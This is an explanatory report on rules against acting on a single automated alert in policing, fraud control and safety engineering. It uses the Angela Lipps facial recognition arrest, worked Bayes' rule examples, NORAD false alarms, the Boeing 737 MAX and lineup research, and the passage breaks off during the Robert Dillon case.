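# Rules Against Acting on a Single Automated Alert: Corroboration and Human Review in Policing and Fraud Control

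## What is a rule against acting on a single automated signal?

Police forces, benefit agencies and banks use software to decide whom to look at more closely. The software may compare one photograph with millions of others, or one set of records with another. An *alert* is an output that singles out a person, account or event for attention. The organisation may then take an *adverse action*, a step that harms someone, such as making an arrest, stopping a benefit, issuing a debt notice or freezing an account.

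In its simplest form, a rule against acting on a single automated signal forbids an adverse action when one alert is the only ground for it. Many versions also specify what else is required, either a second piece of evidence or the judgement of a person with the authority to refuse the action. Organisations adopt these rules because alerts can be wrong, and when a system screens many people to find a few, the wrong alerts can outnumber the right ones even if the system is accurate.

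The July 2025 arrest of Angela Lipps, now the subject of a federal lawsuit, shows how the parts of such a rule fit together and how much people can disagree about whether a check took place.

### The Lipps case

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false identification to get money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Detectives in West Fargo, a separate city, had a similar case. They searched Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service, and it returned a photograph of Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo police shared the result with detectives in Fargo.

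Carmenaty (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*, summarises Lipps's version of what followed, from a complaint she filed on 15 September 2026. West Fargo police did not think the result was strong enough on its own to bring charges, but Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, went ahead. On 30 June 2025 North Dakota charged Lipps with eight felonies, and a nationwide warrant followed. On 14 July a US Marshals task force arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after a neighbour's children.

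She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and another 55 in Fargo, on a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, court records connect part of her time in the Tennessee jail to probation violations unrelated to the banks. By the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), her lawyer told Fargo police on 12 December that she had an alibi, detectives first interviewed her on 19 December, and by 23 December the detective, the prosecutor and the judge had agreed to drop the charges. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She says she had lost her home and her car by the time the charges were dropped.

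Much of this story is allegation, and the city contests it. Lipps alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and that he presented a lead as an identification. WRGA's *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026) reports that she also alleges he never looked at her financial or travel records and never showed the bank tellers a photo lineup, in which a witness looks at photographs of several people, including the suspect, and says whether any is the offender. The city and Heck deny that he treated the result as a positive identification or stopped investigating after he got it. They say investigators used facial recognition alongside other methods. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that they concede the department had no formal written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training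 in it. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 the city was asking the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would bar Lipps from bringing it again.

The police have admitted less than the complaint alleges, and they did so in stages. On 17 March 2026 the Fargo police chief, Dave Zibolski, was still defending the "checks and balances" in the process. A week later he apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, whom he had not yet ruled out as a suspect. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports his explanation that West Fargo police had searched the photograph on a fake ID card, and that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that the surveillance photographs were submitted with it. West Fargo police told MPR News that their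 detectives "did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest" in their own incident. That is consistent with Lipps's claim that they declined to charge her because nothing corroborated the match, but it does not confirm it.

Accounts still differ on which photograph the software searched. According to the charging documents, as described in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the software identified Lipps as the woman in the surveillance videos. Lipps's complaint and the police chief both now identify the photograph as the one on the fake ID. The chief's account deserves more weight because he gave it after looking into the matter and it reflects badly on his own department. The charging documents may differ because detectives believed the surveillance images had gone through the system. A second discrepancy is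 harder to explain. Carmenaty reports that, according to the complaint, Heck had results from the state's intelligence centre as well as from West Fargo, but Zibolski said that he himself sent the surveillance photographs to the state system only in March 2026.

The photograph matters because a fraudster can put anybody's picture on a card. As Zibolski said, carrying a fake ID "doesn't necessarily mean that I am the person that's in that fake ID". A *false positive* is an alert about a person or event that is not what the system's output indicates. If the bank records are right, the alert was a false positive for everyone who read it as "this is the bank thief". The software may have confused Lipps with a stranger who resembles her, or it may have correctly recognised her picture on a card that somebody else was using. A better algorithm would help only with the first problem.

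### How a facial recognition search produces candidates

In a facial recognition search, police submit an image of an unknown person (the probe image). The software reduces the face to measurements, compares them with those of every face in a database and sorts the results by similarity. In England and Wales, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the system then gives a trained operator a list of the most similar images. The operator decides whether any match, and an investigating officer makes further checks.

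A list that ranks faces by similarity always has somebody at the top. If the offender is in the database, that person may well be the offender. If not, it is the innocent person who looks most like the probe image. The operator can set a minimum similarity below which the software returns nobody, but a higher threshold that excludes more strangers also misses more of the people the police are looking for. A larger database is more likely to contain the offender, but also more likely to contain a close lookalike.

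Accuracy figures can hide this. The guide cites laboratory tests in which the algorithm behind the UK's Police National Database found the correct match in 99% of searches, at the settings the police use. But that figure covers only searches where there was a correct match to find. An officer with a list of candidates usually cannot know whether there is one, and the 99% figure does not help them work it out.

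Police and vendors therefore describe a match as an *investigative lead*, which justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. According to Lipps's complaint, Clearview AI requires its users to treat matches this way.

### Where a rule can intervene

Before an alert leads to an arrest, somebody normally reviews it and somebody with authority decides to act on it. Lipps's case went through all of these steps. The day after the chief's press conference, the Fargo Police Department issued a policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which sets a rule for nearly every step.

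| Step | In the Lipps case | Under Fargo's policy since 25 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | West Fargo police searched the photograph on a fake ID, by the chief's account | A supervisor must approve the request; officers should submit every image from the incident and may not use another police department's system |
| Alert | Clearview AI returned a photograph of Lipps | The result counts only as an investigative lead |
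| Review and decision | Heck sought charges, prosecutors approved them and a judge issued the warrant | Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the investigator and a supervisor must make sure that independent evidence supports the match |
| Action | A US Marshals task force arrested Lipps | Officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a match |

The last row contains a *single-signal prohibition*, a rule that one alert may not be the only basis for an adverse action. The row above it contains a *corroboration requirement*, under which further evidence must support the alert before anyone acts on it. The prohibition is much weaker, because anything in the file besides the alert satisfies it, however little that adds. Even if Fargo had banned relying "solely" on a facial recognition match at the time, the ban would not have stopped this arrest if investigators also used other methods, as the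 city maintains.

The supervisor in the same row comes close to being a *named reviewer*, meaning an identified person who examines the alert, can reject it and is recorded as responsible for the decision. Fargo's policy requires officers to record who requested a search and to confirm that it had prior approval, but it does not require them to record which supervisor agreed that the finished case was ready for a prosecutor.

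### More evidence, or another judge of the same evidence

These rules come in two kinds, which guard against different mistakes. One requires the organisation to find out more about the person flagged, and the other requires it to have a second person review the information it already has. Many policies combine the two.

Further evidence can expose an error even when nobody understands how it happened. Lipps's bank records cleared her in December 2025. They showed a purchase in Tennessee on the day of a theft in Fargo, which was evidence against her guilt whatever the software did and whichever picture it used. The department dropped the case without knowing what was wrong with the match, and Zibolski says he learned only in March 2026 that the surveillance photographs had never gone into the search. Lipps argues that the same records would have cleared her before the warrant if a detective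 had checked them.

But a requirement for more evidence does little good if people accept weak evidence. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, which drew on local reporting and was published before the complaint appeared, described a detective who compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photograph. He could have regarded this as corroboration, but the software had selected her because her face resembled one in the case, so a second finding of resemblance added very little new information. The requirement can also let a guilty person go free when the alert is correct, because sometimes there is no further evidence, or none that the police have the resources to look for. West Fargo charged nobody for its own incident.

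A second person's review can catch errors that are visible in the file. A supervisor might notice that the probe image is poor, or that nobody has shown photographs to the tellers. Lipps alleges that the woman in the surveillance video had a different build and lacked the tattoo that Lipps has on her neck. If so, anyone who compared the video with her picture could have raised a doubt. A reviewer can also send the case back. Zibolski made this argument for his new procedure in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), saying that a supervisor might now tell a detective to try other steps before going to the prosecutor. The two families of rules then work together, because the reviewer asks for more evidence.

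A reviewer cannot see what the file leaves out. KVRR reported in *Moorhead attorney hired to determine if lawsuit will be filed* that the police chief first defended the arrest by saying that prosecutors had approved the charges and a judge had issued the warrant after reviewing the results of the investigation. Both could have refused, so in one sense the case had more review than most internal policies would require. But if the papers in front of them described a match with the surveillance video, they had no way of discovering that the search had used a picture from a fake ID. Lipps alleges that Heck failed to disclose this, while the city denies that his statements misrepresented the results. If, as the chief says, the detectives did not know it themselves, even a candid file would have misled every reviewer, however many there were.

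According to the complaint, West Fargo let only specially trained officers use the tool and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. Fargo, which had no policy, made the arrest. This one comparison cannot show that the policies explain the different decisions, because the departments were investigating different incidents and West Fargo's detectives may have had a weaker case. It does show a practical weakness in such rules. West Fargo's policy governed what its own officers did with the match, but once they shared it at Fargo's request, the decision belonged to a department that had no such rule.

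## Why demand a second signal, and when is one enough?

Requiring corroboration takes up investigators' time and lets some guilty people escape. The argument for requiring it anyway starts from arithmetic about rare events, which is easiest to follow in an invented example.

### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a benefit agency receives 1,000,000 claims and 1% of them are fraudulent. That 1% is the *base rate*, the share of screened cases that really are what the system is meant to detect. The agency's software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims but also 5% of the honest ones.

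The software therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and misses 1,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claims. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 alerts, about 15%, are correct. An official deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know this share, which is called the *positive predictive value*. If the agency stopped every flagged payment, it would stop more than five honest payments for each fraudulent one.

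Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that works for any numbers. There are two ways to calculate the share of all claims that are both fraudulent and flagged. One is to multiply the share that are fraudulent by the share of those that the software flags. The other is to multiply the share that the software flags by the share of flags that are correct. Both describe the same group of claims, so the two products are equal:

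P(flag) × P(fraud, given a flag) = P(fraud) × P(flag, given fraud)

Dividing both sides by P(flag) leaves the positive predictive value on its own:

P(fraud, given a flag) = P(fraud) × P(flag, given fraud) / P(flag)

Fraudulent and honest claims can both trigger flags, so P(flag) = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. The probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is therefore 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%.

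The software wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, but 85% of its flags are wrong. Honest claims far outnumber flagged ones, so even 5% of them is enough to make up most of the flags.

The base rate affects the positive predictive value far more than the software's ability to find fraud does. If the software caught every fraudulent claim, the positive predictive value would rise only from 15% to 17%. If staff instead ran the existing software on a group of claims in which 10% were fraudulent, perhaps because they already had some reason to suspect that group, 67% of the flags would be correct. An agency therefore cannot judge how far to trust an alert from a vendor's accuracy figures alone. It also needs to know the base rate among the people it screens.

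### What a second check changes

Suppose the agency puts every flagged claim through a second, equally accurate check that does not tend to make mistakes on the same claims as the first. (Whether this is true in practice is a harder question.) The second check confirms 90% of the 9,000 correct alerts, leaving 8,100, and 5% of the 49,500 false ones, leaving 2,475. About 77% of the remaining alerts are correct.

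The jump is so large because each independent flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. A fraudulent claim is 18 times as likely as an honest one to raise a flag (90% against 5%). Before any check, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 1 to 99. One flag raises them to 18 to 99, and a second raises them to 324 to 99, which is the 77%. A third would raise the probability to 98%.

The second check wrongly clears 900 fraudulent claims, so missed frauds rise from 1,000 to 1,900. It also lets 47,025 honest claimants keep their payments, or about 52 for each extra fraud missed. Most people would probably accept that trade-off if a single alert would otherwise cut off somebody's income, but they might not if it would only lead to a letter asking for a payslip.

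### When one alert justifies action

Decision theory has a simple rule for this choice. Call the probability that an alert is correct *p*, the cost of a wrongful action *W* and the cost of a missed case *M*. Acting does harm only if the alert is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Doing nothing does harm only if the alert is right, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × W, and rearranging that gives:

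p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful stop is as bad as a missed fraud, the agency should act when the probability of fraud is above 50%. One alert gives a probability of only 15%, but two alerts are enough. If a wrongful stop is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%, which two alerts barely exceed. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that is taken literally as a ratio of harms, the threshold is 91%, and even two alerts are not enough. But if the action is only a letter, and a needless letter does a tenth of the harm of a missed fraud, the threshold drops to 9%, so the agency can write to everyone the software flags.

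One signal can therefore be enough when the action is mild or easy to undo, because W is small. It can also be enough when waiting would be disastrous, because M is large. This problem is most acute with police alerts that leave officers only minutes to decide. A single signal may also be so strong that p exceeds even a high threshold.

Organisations tend to overestimate how easily they can undo their actions. An agency can restart a payment in an afternoon, but a claimant who missed the rent in the meantime may already have lost their tenancy. Lipps was released once prosecutors dropped the charges, but by her account she had no home to go back to.

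The rule also leaves out the option of finding out more before deciding, which a corroboration requirement is meant to secure. Suppose again that a wrongful stop and a missed fraud are equally bad, each counting as one unit of harm. Acting on all 58,500 alerts does 49,500 units of harm, and ignoring them all does 9,000. Checking every alert and acting only on those the check confirms does 3,375 (2,475 wrongful stops and 900 missed frauds). Compared with ignoring the alerts, checking prevents 5,625 units of harm, or roughly a tenth of a unit per alert. The check is therefore worth making only if it costs less than about a tenth of the harm of a missed fraud.

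Although the calculation is simple, a fixed rule is useful because officials, such as a detective with a list of candidate faces, rarely know p. It also helps because W and M fall on different people. The agency loses money when it misses a fraud, while the claimant bears most of the harm of a wrongful stop. An agency that weighed only its own losses would set the threshold too low, and an outside rule can correct for that. But a rule requiring two signals ignores how strong they are, so it will sometimes block action on one very strong signal or allow it on two weak ones.

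### DNA matches and the size of the database

DNA is the obvious candidate for a signal strong enough to stand alone. A laboratory measures a crime-scene sample at points where people's DNA varies, and software compares the resulting profile with stored ones. The chance that an unrelated person shares a complete profile can be below one in a billion. Suppose that any one of a million people could have left the sample and that police have no other evidence. The odds against a given person start at about a million to one. A match multiplies the odds that this person left the sample by a billion, which makes them 1,000 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.9%.

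Police and laboratories nonetheless usually confirm a database hit by taking a fresh sample from the person and comparing it with the crime-scene profile. This makes sense because a stored profile is more likely to carry the wrong name than to match by coincidence. If one profile in 10,000 is misnamed (an invented rate), about one hit in 10,000 identifies the wrong person, even if the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion. A cheek swab exposes that error, and is a mild enough step that the hit easily justifies it. The swab is worth taking if a wrongful prosecution does more than 10,000 times as much harm as a swab, which seems likely.

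A fresh sample from the suspect establishes only whose DNA is in the crime-scene sample. If a technician contaminated that sample with the suspect's DNA, or the suspect had innocently handled the object a week earlier, the second test will match just as well as the first. To catch those errors, police need another kind of evidence, such as a record of where the suspect was.

Damaged samples, however, may yield only part of a profile. If one person in a million shares that part, a search of 20 million unrelated people will return about 20 innocent matches. The expected number of innocent matches is the size of the database multiplied by the chance that any one innocent person matches. A larger database therefore produces more of them without increasing the number of offenders to find.

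The same arithmetic applies to facial recognition. Suppose that the software, at a given setting, wrongly matches a probe image with one stranger in a million and finds the offender in 90% of searches when he is in the database. Suppose also that a local database of 100,000 people includes the offender 30% of the time, and a national one of 10 million includes him 90% of the time.

| | Local database | National database |
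|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Correct candidates per search, on average | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Innocent candidates per search, on average | 0.1 | 10 |
| Share of candidates who are the offender | 73% | 7% |

The national search is three times as likely to find the offender, but each name it returns is far less likely to be the offender's.

A match from a large database is as strong as an equally close match with somebody police already suspected. But police had some reason to suspect that person, and that reason may already amount to a second signal. When the search itself picks out a person, as it did Lipps, police start with only the match.

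### Missile warning: two kinds of sensor

Engineers had to settle this trade-off long before police had facial recognition. The most extreme case is the system that warns the United States of a nuclear attack. No such attack has occurred so far, and either a false alarm or a missed attack could be catastrophic.

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars later track the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated a run of false alarms, call this "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, meaning that the two sources respond to different physical effects. Events in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a launch to a heat sensor, but they are unlikely to produce anything a radar could track. Waiting for radar to confirm a land-based launch would take several minutes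 of a flight of about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines could arrive sooner.

The designers kept the satellites sensitive to avoid missing a launch, so staff had a lot to check. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, by the senators' count, they held 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate sensor detections or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, and none reached the level that brings in the president. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences, adding one on 6 June 1980. A memo the defence secretary wrote at the time mentions only the lower-level conference that day, which supports the senators' count.

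On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack, meant for a test, got into the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers elsewhere who received data directly from the sensors noticed that it did not match the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, but fighters and the president's airborne command post had already taken off. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

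Nobody established exactly what went wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. The second source had still exposed the error, as the bank records did in Lipps's case.

The false alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending other command posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. In the early hours of 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and soon 200. The Pentagon's command post later received false warnings as well. Both sets of numbers came from the same faulty equipment, so the second command post's warnings did not corroborate the first's. Officers recognised the error because the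 sensors showed nothing, the displays disagreed with one another and the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce.

The bomber crews' actions in the meantime closely followed the logic of the threshold. Under the rules then in force, the duty officer had to alert them on any indication of an attack, and in less than two minutes they were on their way to start their engines. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the command does this "even when the data is known to be ambiguous", to make sure that the aircraft survive. An unconfirmed warning was enough for that step because starting an engine takes little effort and can be reversed, while a bomber still on the runway when a missile lands is a total loss. The crews did not taxi or take off, and nobody began to prepare for retaliation.

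Even alerting crews carried risks. Brown wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American crews preparing and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction, a defence official would give no assurance that this would not happen, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Hart and Goldwater report that after the June incidents, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting crews. Both sets of data appeared on the same boards, so this check took almost no time. The senators also recommended keeping the officers who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who decide how to respond.

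Brown and the political scientist Scott Sagan disagree about how reassuring these incidents are. Brown, who was responsible for the system, concluded that it catches errors before they spread. Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, says the alarms came at fortunate moments. Had one coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have launched bombers or done worse. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one false alarm an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with news of an all-out attack. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980, so the details deserve some caution. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events had continued despite the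 technical repairs. These few escapes are good evidence that a second kind of sensor can expose a false alarm, but they give little reason to think it always will.

The same armed forces accept more false alarms when delay does more harm. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a US instruction from 2011 that newer rules may have replaced. Warnings of an attack on North America had to be "unambiguous", and the system relied on both infrared and radar. Warnings to regional forces within reach of short-range missiles went out as fast as possible, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Those forces used the warnings mainly to protect themselves, for example by taking shelter, so a false alarm did little harm.

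### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and a powerful action

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft carried two such sensors, but a faulty reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified erroneous data from a single sensor as the trigger. The Lion Air jet's sensor was a replacement that a repairer had miscalibrated without anyone noticing.

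The pilots were supposed to be the safeguard. They could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the reading was still high. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, this happened 24 times before the Lion Air crew lost control. A cockpit message that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. The crews could therefore overrule the software but had little help in working out what it was doing. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly a crew reacts.

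Boeing's new software compares the two sensors, and MCAS does not use their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, a figure that Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* attributes to the FAA. With only two sensors, the computer cannot determine which is wrong, so it does nothing. This is acceptable because, as Leeham News points out, pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The threshold for acting should be very high because a wrongful action could kill everyone on board, while failing to act does little harm.

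Boeing also limited the harm MCAS can do when it activates wrongly. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. These limits protect the aircraft even if both sensors give the same wrong reading, which comparing them could not detect. Organisations that act against people can also limit harm by suspending only part of a payment, or by setting a date on which a freeze ends unless somebody renews it.

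Congress has since required that every 737 MAX eventually have a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" or an equivalent (Federal Register, 2025). Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes this as a third source of angle-of-attack data. When two readings conflict, a third can show which is the outlier. Airlines have three years to install the system after the FAA approves the largest model, the 737-10, and Boeing must pay. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that flight tests, which covered the new system, ended in July 2026.

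### Voting: two out of three

In many industrial plants, it isn't safe to do nothing when sensors disagree. A chemical plant may have an automatic system that shuts down a process when the pressure climbs too high. A needless shutdown is expensive and can be hazardous, and a missed one can end in an explosion. If either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown, needless shutdowns become more common. If both must agree, one failed sensor can block a shutdown that the plant needs. Engineers therefore often install three sensors and require any two to agree, so that a single faulty sensor can't cause a needless shutdown or block a necessary one.

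The benefit agency's figures show how much requiring a second signal helps. Each check in the table catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, and the checks' errors are independent.

| The agency acts on a claim if | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| its only check flags the claim | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| either of two checks flags it | 100 | 96,525 | 9% |
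| both of two checks flag it | 1,900 | 2,475 | 77% |
| at least two of three checks flag it | 280 | about 7,180 | 58% |

Requiring two of three checks to agree misses fewer frauds than relying on a single check, and flags far fewer honest people. Requiring two of two to agree flags even fewer honest people, so an agency that cared above all about not harming honest claimants would still choose that rule.

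The gain comes from running at least two checks on all 1,000,000 claims, so that the second can find frauds the first missed. Police forces and benefit agencies usually look for further evidence only after an alert, and only about the people it names. That evidence can clear an innocent person but can't identify a guilty one whom the first system missed. A corroboration requirement in these fields therefore nearly always reduces wrongful actions but increases missed cases, whereas three sensors on a pressure vessel can reduce both.

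Even in a plant, the arithmetic holds only if the sensors fail independently. If all three read from one pipe and it blocks, they will all give the same wrong reading.

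## When is a second signal independent of the first?

In the benefit agency example, the second fraud check raised the share of correct alerts from 15% to 77%. This assumes that the two checks did not tend to make mistakes on the same claims. An *independent signal* is evidence that does not derive from the alert and does not tend to be wrong in the same cases. Much of what organisations accept as corroboration is not independent, and sometimes this is hard to see from the file.

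### Agreeing for the right reason

Two good checks should often agree, because both respond to real fraud. What matters is whether they also agree when they are wrong, so the place to look is among honest claims alone. Two checks are *conditionally independent* if, among honest claims, a mistake by the first makes a mistake by the second neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among fraudulent ones. For honest claims, this means:

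P(both flag, given honest) = P(first flags, given honest) × P(second flags, given honest)

Each check wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, so together they wrongly flag 5% × 5% = 0.25% of them, which is the 2,475 in the earlier calculation. If the errors are related, that multiplication gives the wrong answer, and the agency needs a version that always holds:

P(both flag, given honest) = P(first flags, given honest) × P(second flags, given honest and already flagged)

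Suppose both checks use the same out-of-date wage records, and the second repeats 60% of the first one's false alerts. Both checks now wrongly flag 5% × 60% = 3% of honest claims, or 29,700 people. The second check still confirms 8,100 fraudulent claims, but only 21% of the confirmed alerts are correct.

An independent flag multiplied the odds of fraud by 18. The related check multiplies them by only 1.5 because it confirms 60% of false alerts as well as 90% of correct ones. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks.

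| Share of the first check's false alerts that the second repeats | Honest claims flagged twice | Share of confirmed alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2,475 | 77% |
| 20% | 9,900 | 45% |
| 60% | 29,700 | 21% |
| 90% | 44,550 | 15% |

In the last row, the second check is as likely to confirm a false alert as a correct one, so the agency learns nothing from it about whether an alert is correct.

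Testing the second check by itself would not reveal the problem. The check could repeat 60% of the first check's false alerts, flag about 2% of the other honest claims, and still have the 5% overall error rate its vendor promised. To find the overlap, the agency has to run both checks on the same claims and investigate enough of them to learn which were honest.

### Why a lineup adds little after a face search

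Police who have a face match often show a witness a lineup of the suspect's photograph and, typically, five fillers, which are photographs of people the police know to be innocent. The lineup looks like a separate source of evidence because the witness saw the offender in person, has not seen the software's results and can say that the offender is not there.

Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, explains why the witness's choice is weaker evidence than it seems. Wessler is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants to ban police from using face recognition, but the argument does not depend on whether a ban is justified.

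When the offender is not in the database, face recognition software returns innocent people who look like him. If police put one of them in a lineup, the fillers may fit the same general description, but nobody picked them out of millions of faces for looking like the offender. The innocent suspect will therefore probably look more like the offender than any filler does. A witness who picks whoever best fits her memory will then wrongly pick him because he resembles the offender, which is also why the software returned him.

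Suppose police hold lineups for 100 suspects found this way, 20 of whom are guilty. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time, so they make 10 correct picks. If the 80 innocent suspects looked no more like the offender than the fillers do, witnesses might pick them 10% of the time. That would add 8 wrong picks, and 10 of the 18 suspects picked, or 56%, would be guilty. If witnesses instead pick the innocent suspects 30% of the time because they resemble the offender, there are 24 wrong picks, and only 10 of the 34 suspects picked, or 29%, are guilty.

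In the second case, the pick raises the probability of guilt from 20% to 29%, far below what most people would infer from an eyewitness identification. When the witness does not pick the suspect, the probability falls only to 15%, so a failure to pick does little to clear the suspect either.

The result also depends heavily on how much reason police had to suspect the person beforehand. In the earlier example of a national database, only 7% of the candidates were the offender. If a witness picked one of them from the weaker kind of lineup, the probability that this person was the offender would rise to 11%. If detectives had already found separate evidence that put the probability at 60%, the same pick would raise it to 71%. In 2020, the psychologist Gary Wells and several colleagues recommended that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect a particular person before putting them in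 a lineup, and the base rate is one of the main reasons for this recommendation.

The order in which detectives hold a lineup and look for other evidence matters in practice, even though Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whichever evidence comes first. A detective with a confident witness has less reason to keep looking, and a witness who has seen the suspect's photograph may later remember the photograph instead of the offender.

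### An experiment on suspects who stand out

Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, measured what happens when only the suspect in a lineup has a feature the witness remembers. Each of their 8,925 participants watched one of four 30-second films of a staged crime, spent eight minutes on other tasks, and then viewed six photographs. Participants could choose a photograph or say that the culprit was not present.

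Every culprit had a distinctive facial feature. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had it. In the fair ones, the researchers either added a similar feature to all six faces or hid that part of every face.

| | Unfair lineups | Fair lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who picked the guilty suspect, when present | 57% | 28–31% |
| Participants who picked the innocent suspect, when the culprit was absent | 36% | about 9% |
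| Participants who picked nobody, when the culprit was absent | 43% | 45–47% |

The 9% is an estimate. The fair lineups without a culprit had no designated innocent suspect, so the researchers divided the number of mistaken picks by six.

When the culprit was absent, more than half of the participants still picked someone, whichever lineup they saw. In a fair lineup most of them picked a filler, which does no harm because police know that fillers are innocent, but in the unfair lineups most picked the suspect. If police start with a 20% probability that the suspect is guilty, these figures imply that the probability rises to about 45% when a witness picks the suspect from a fair lineup and 28% when the lineup is unfair. But participants also picked the guilty suspect about half as often from fair lineups as from unfair ones.

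Identifications of the suspect were less accurate in the unfair lineups at every level of witness confidence, even the highest. Colloff and colleagues suggest that people do not realise the feature they are relying on is unhelpful, so they do not lower their confidence.

The experiment tested distinctive features, not lookalikes chosen by software, so applying its result to facial recognition is an inference. A general resemblance could have a larger or smaller effect, but it would probably be harder to correct, because police cannot hide it by covering part of all six photographs, as they can with a scar. They could take the fillers from the same search, so that every face in the lineup is a lookalike. That should spread mistaken picks more evenly, but it would also make a guilty suspect harder to recognise.

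Wessler reports that after a third wrongful arrest in Detroit became public, the city's police chief said that going straight from a match to a lineup could "taint the photo lineup". By April 2026 Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, knew of 14 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, and attributed at least seven to lineups tainted in this way. These cases show that the error happens but not how often, because nobody has a comparable list of lineups in which a witness correctly rejected a lookalike or correctly picked an offender.

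### Robert Dillon: a witness picks the software's suspect

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. The fullest account is the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which gives his side of a lawsuit against the officers and agencies.

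According to the complaint, an officer photographed a computer screen playing the restaurant's surveillance footage, and those photographs probably became the probe images. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that Dillon was a "93% match". Such a score is the software's measure of how similar two faces are, and does not mean there is a 93% chance that they belong to the same person.

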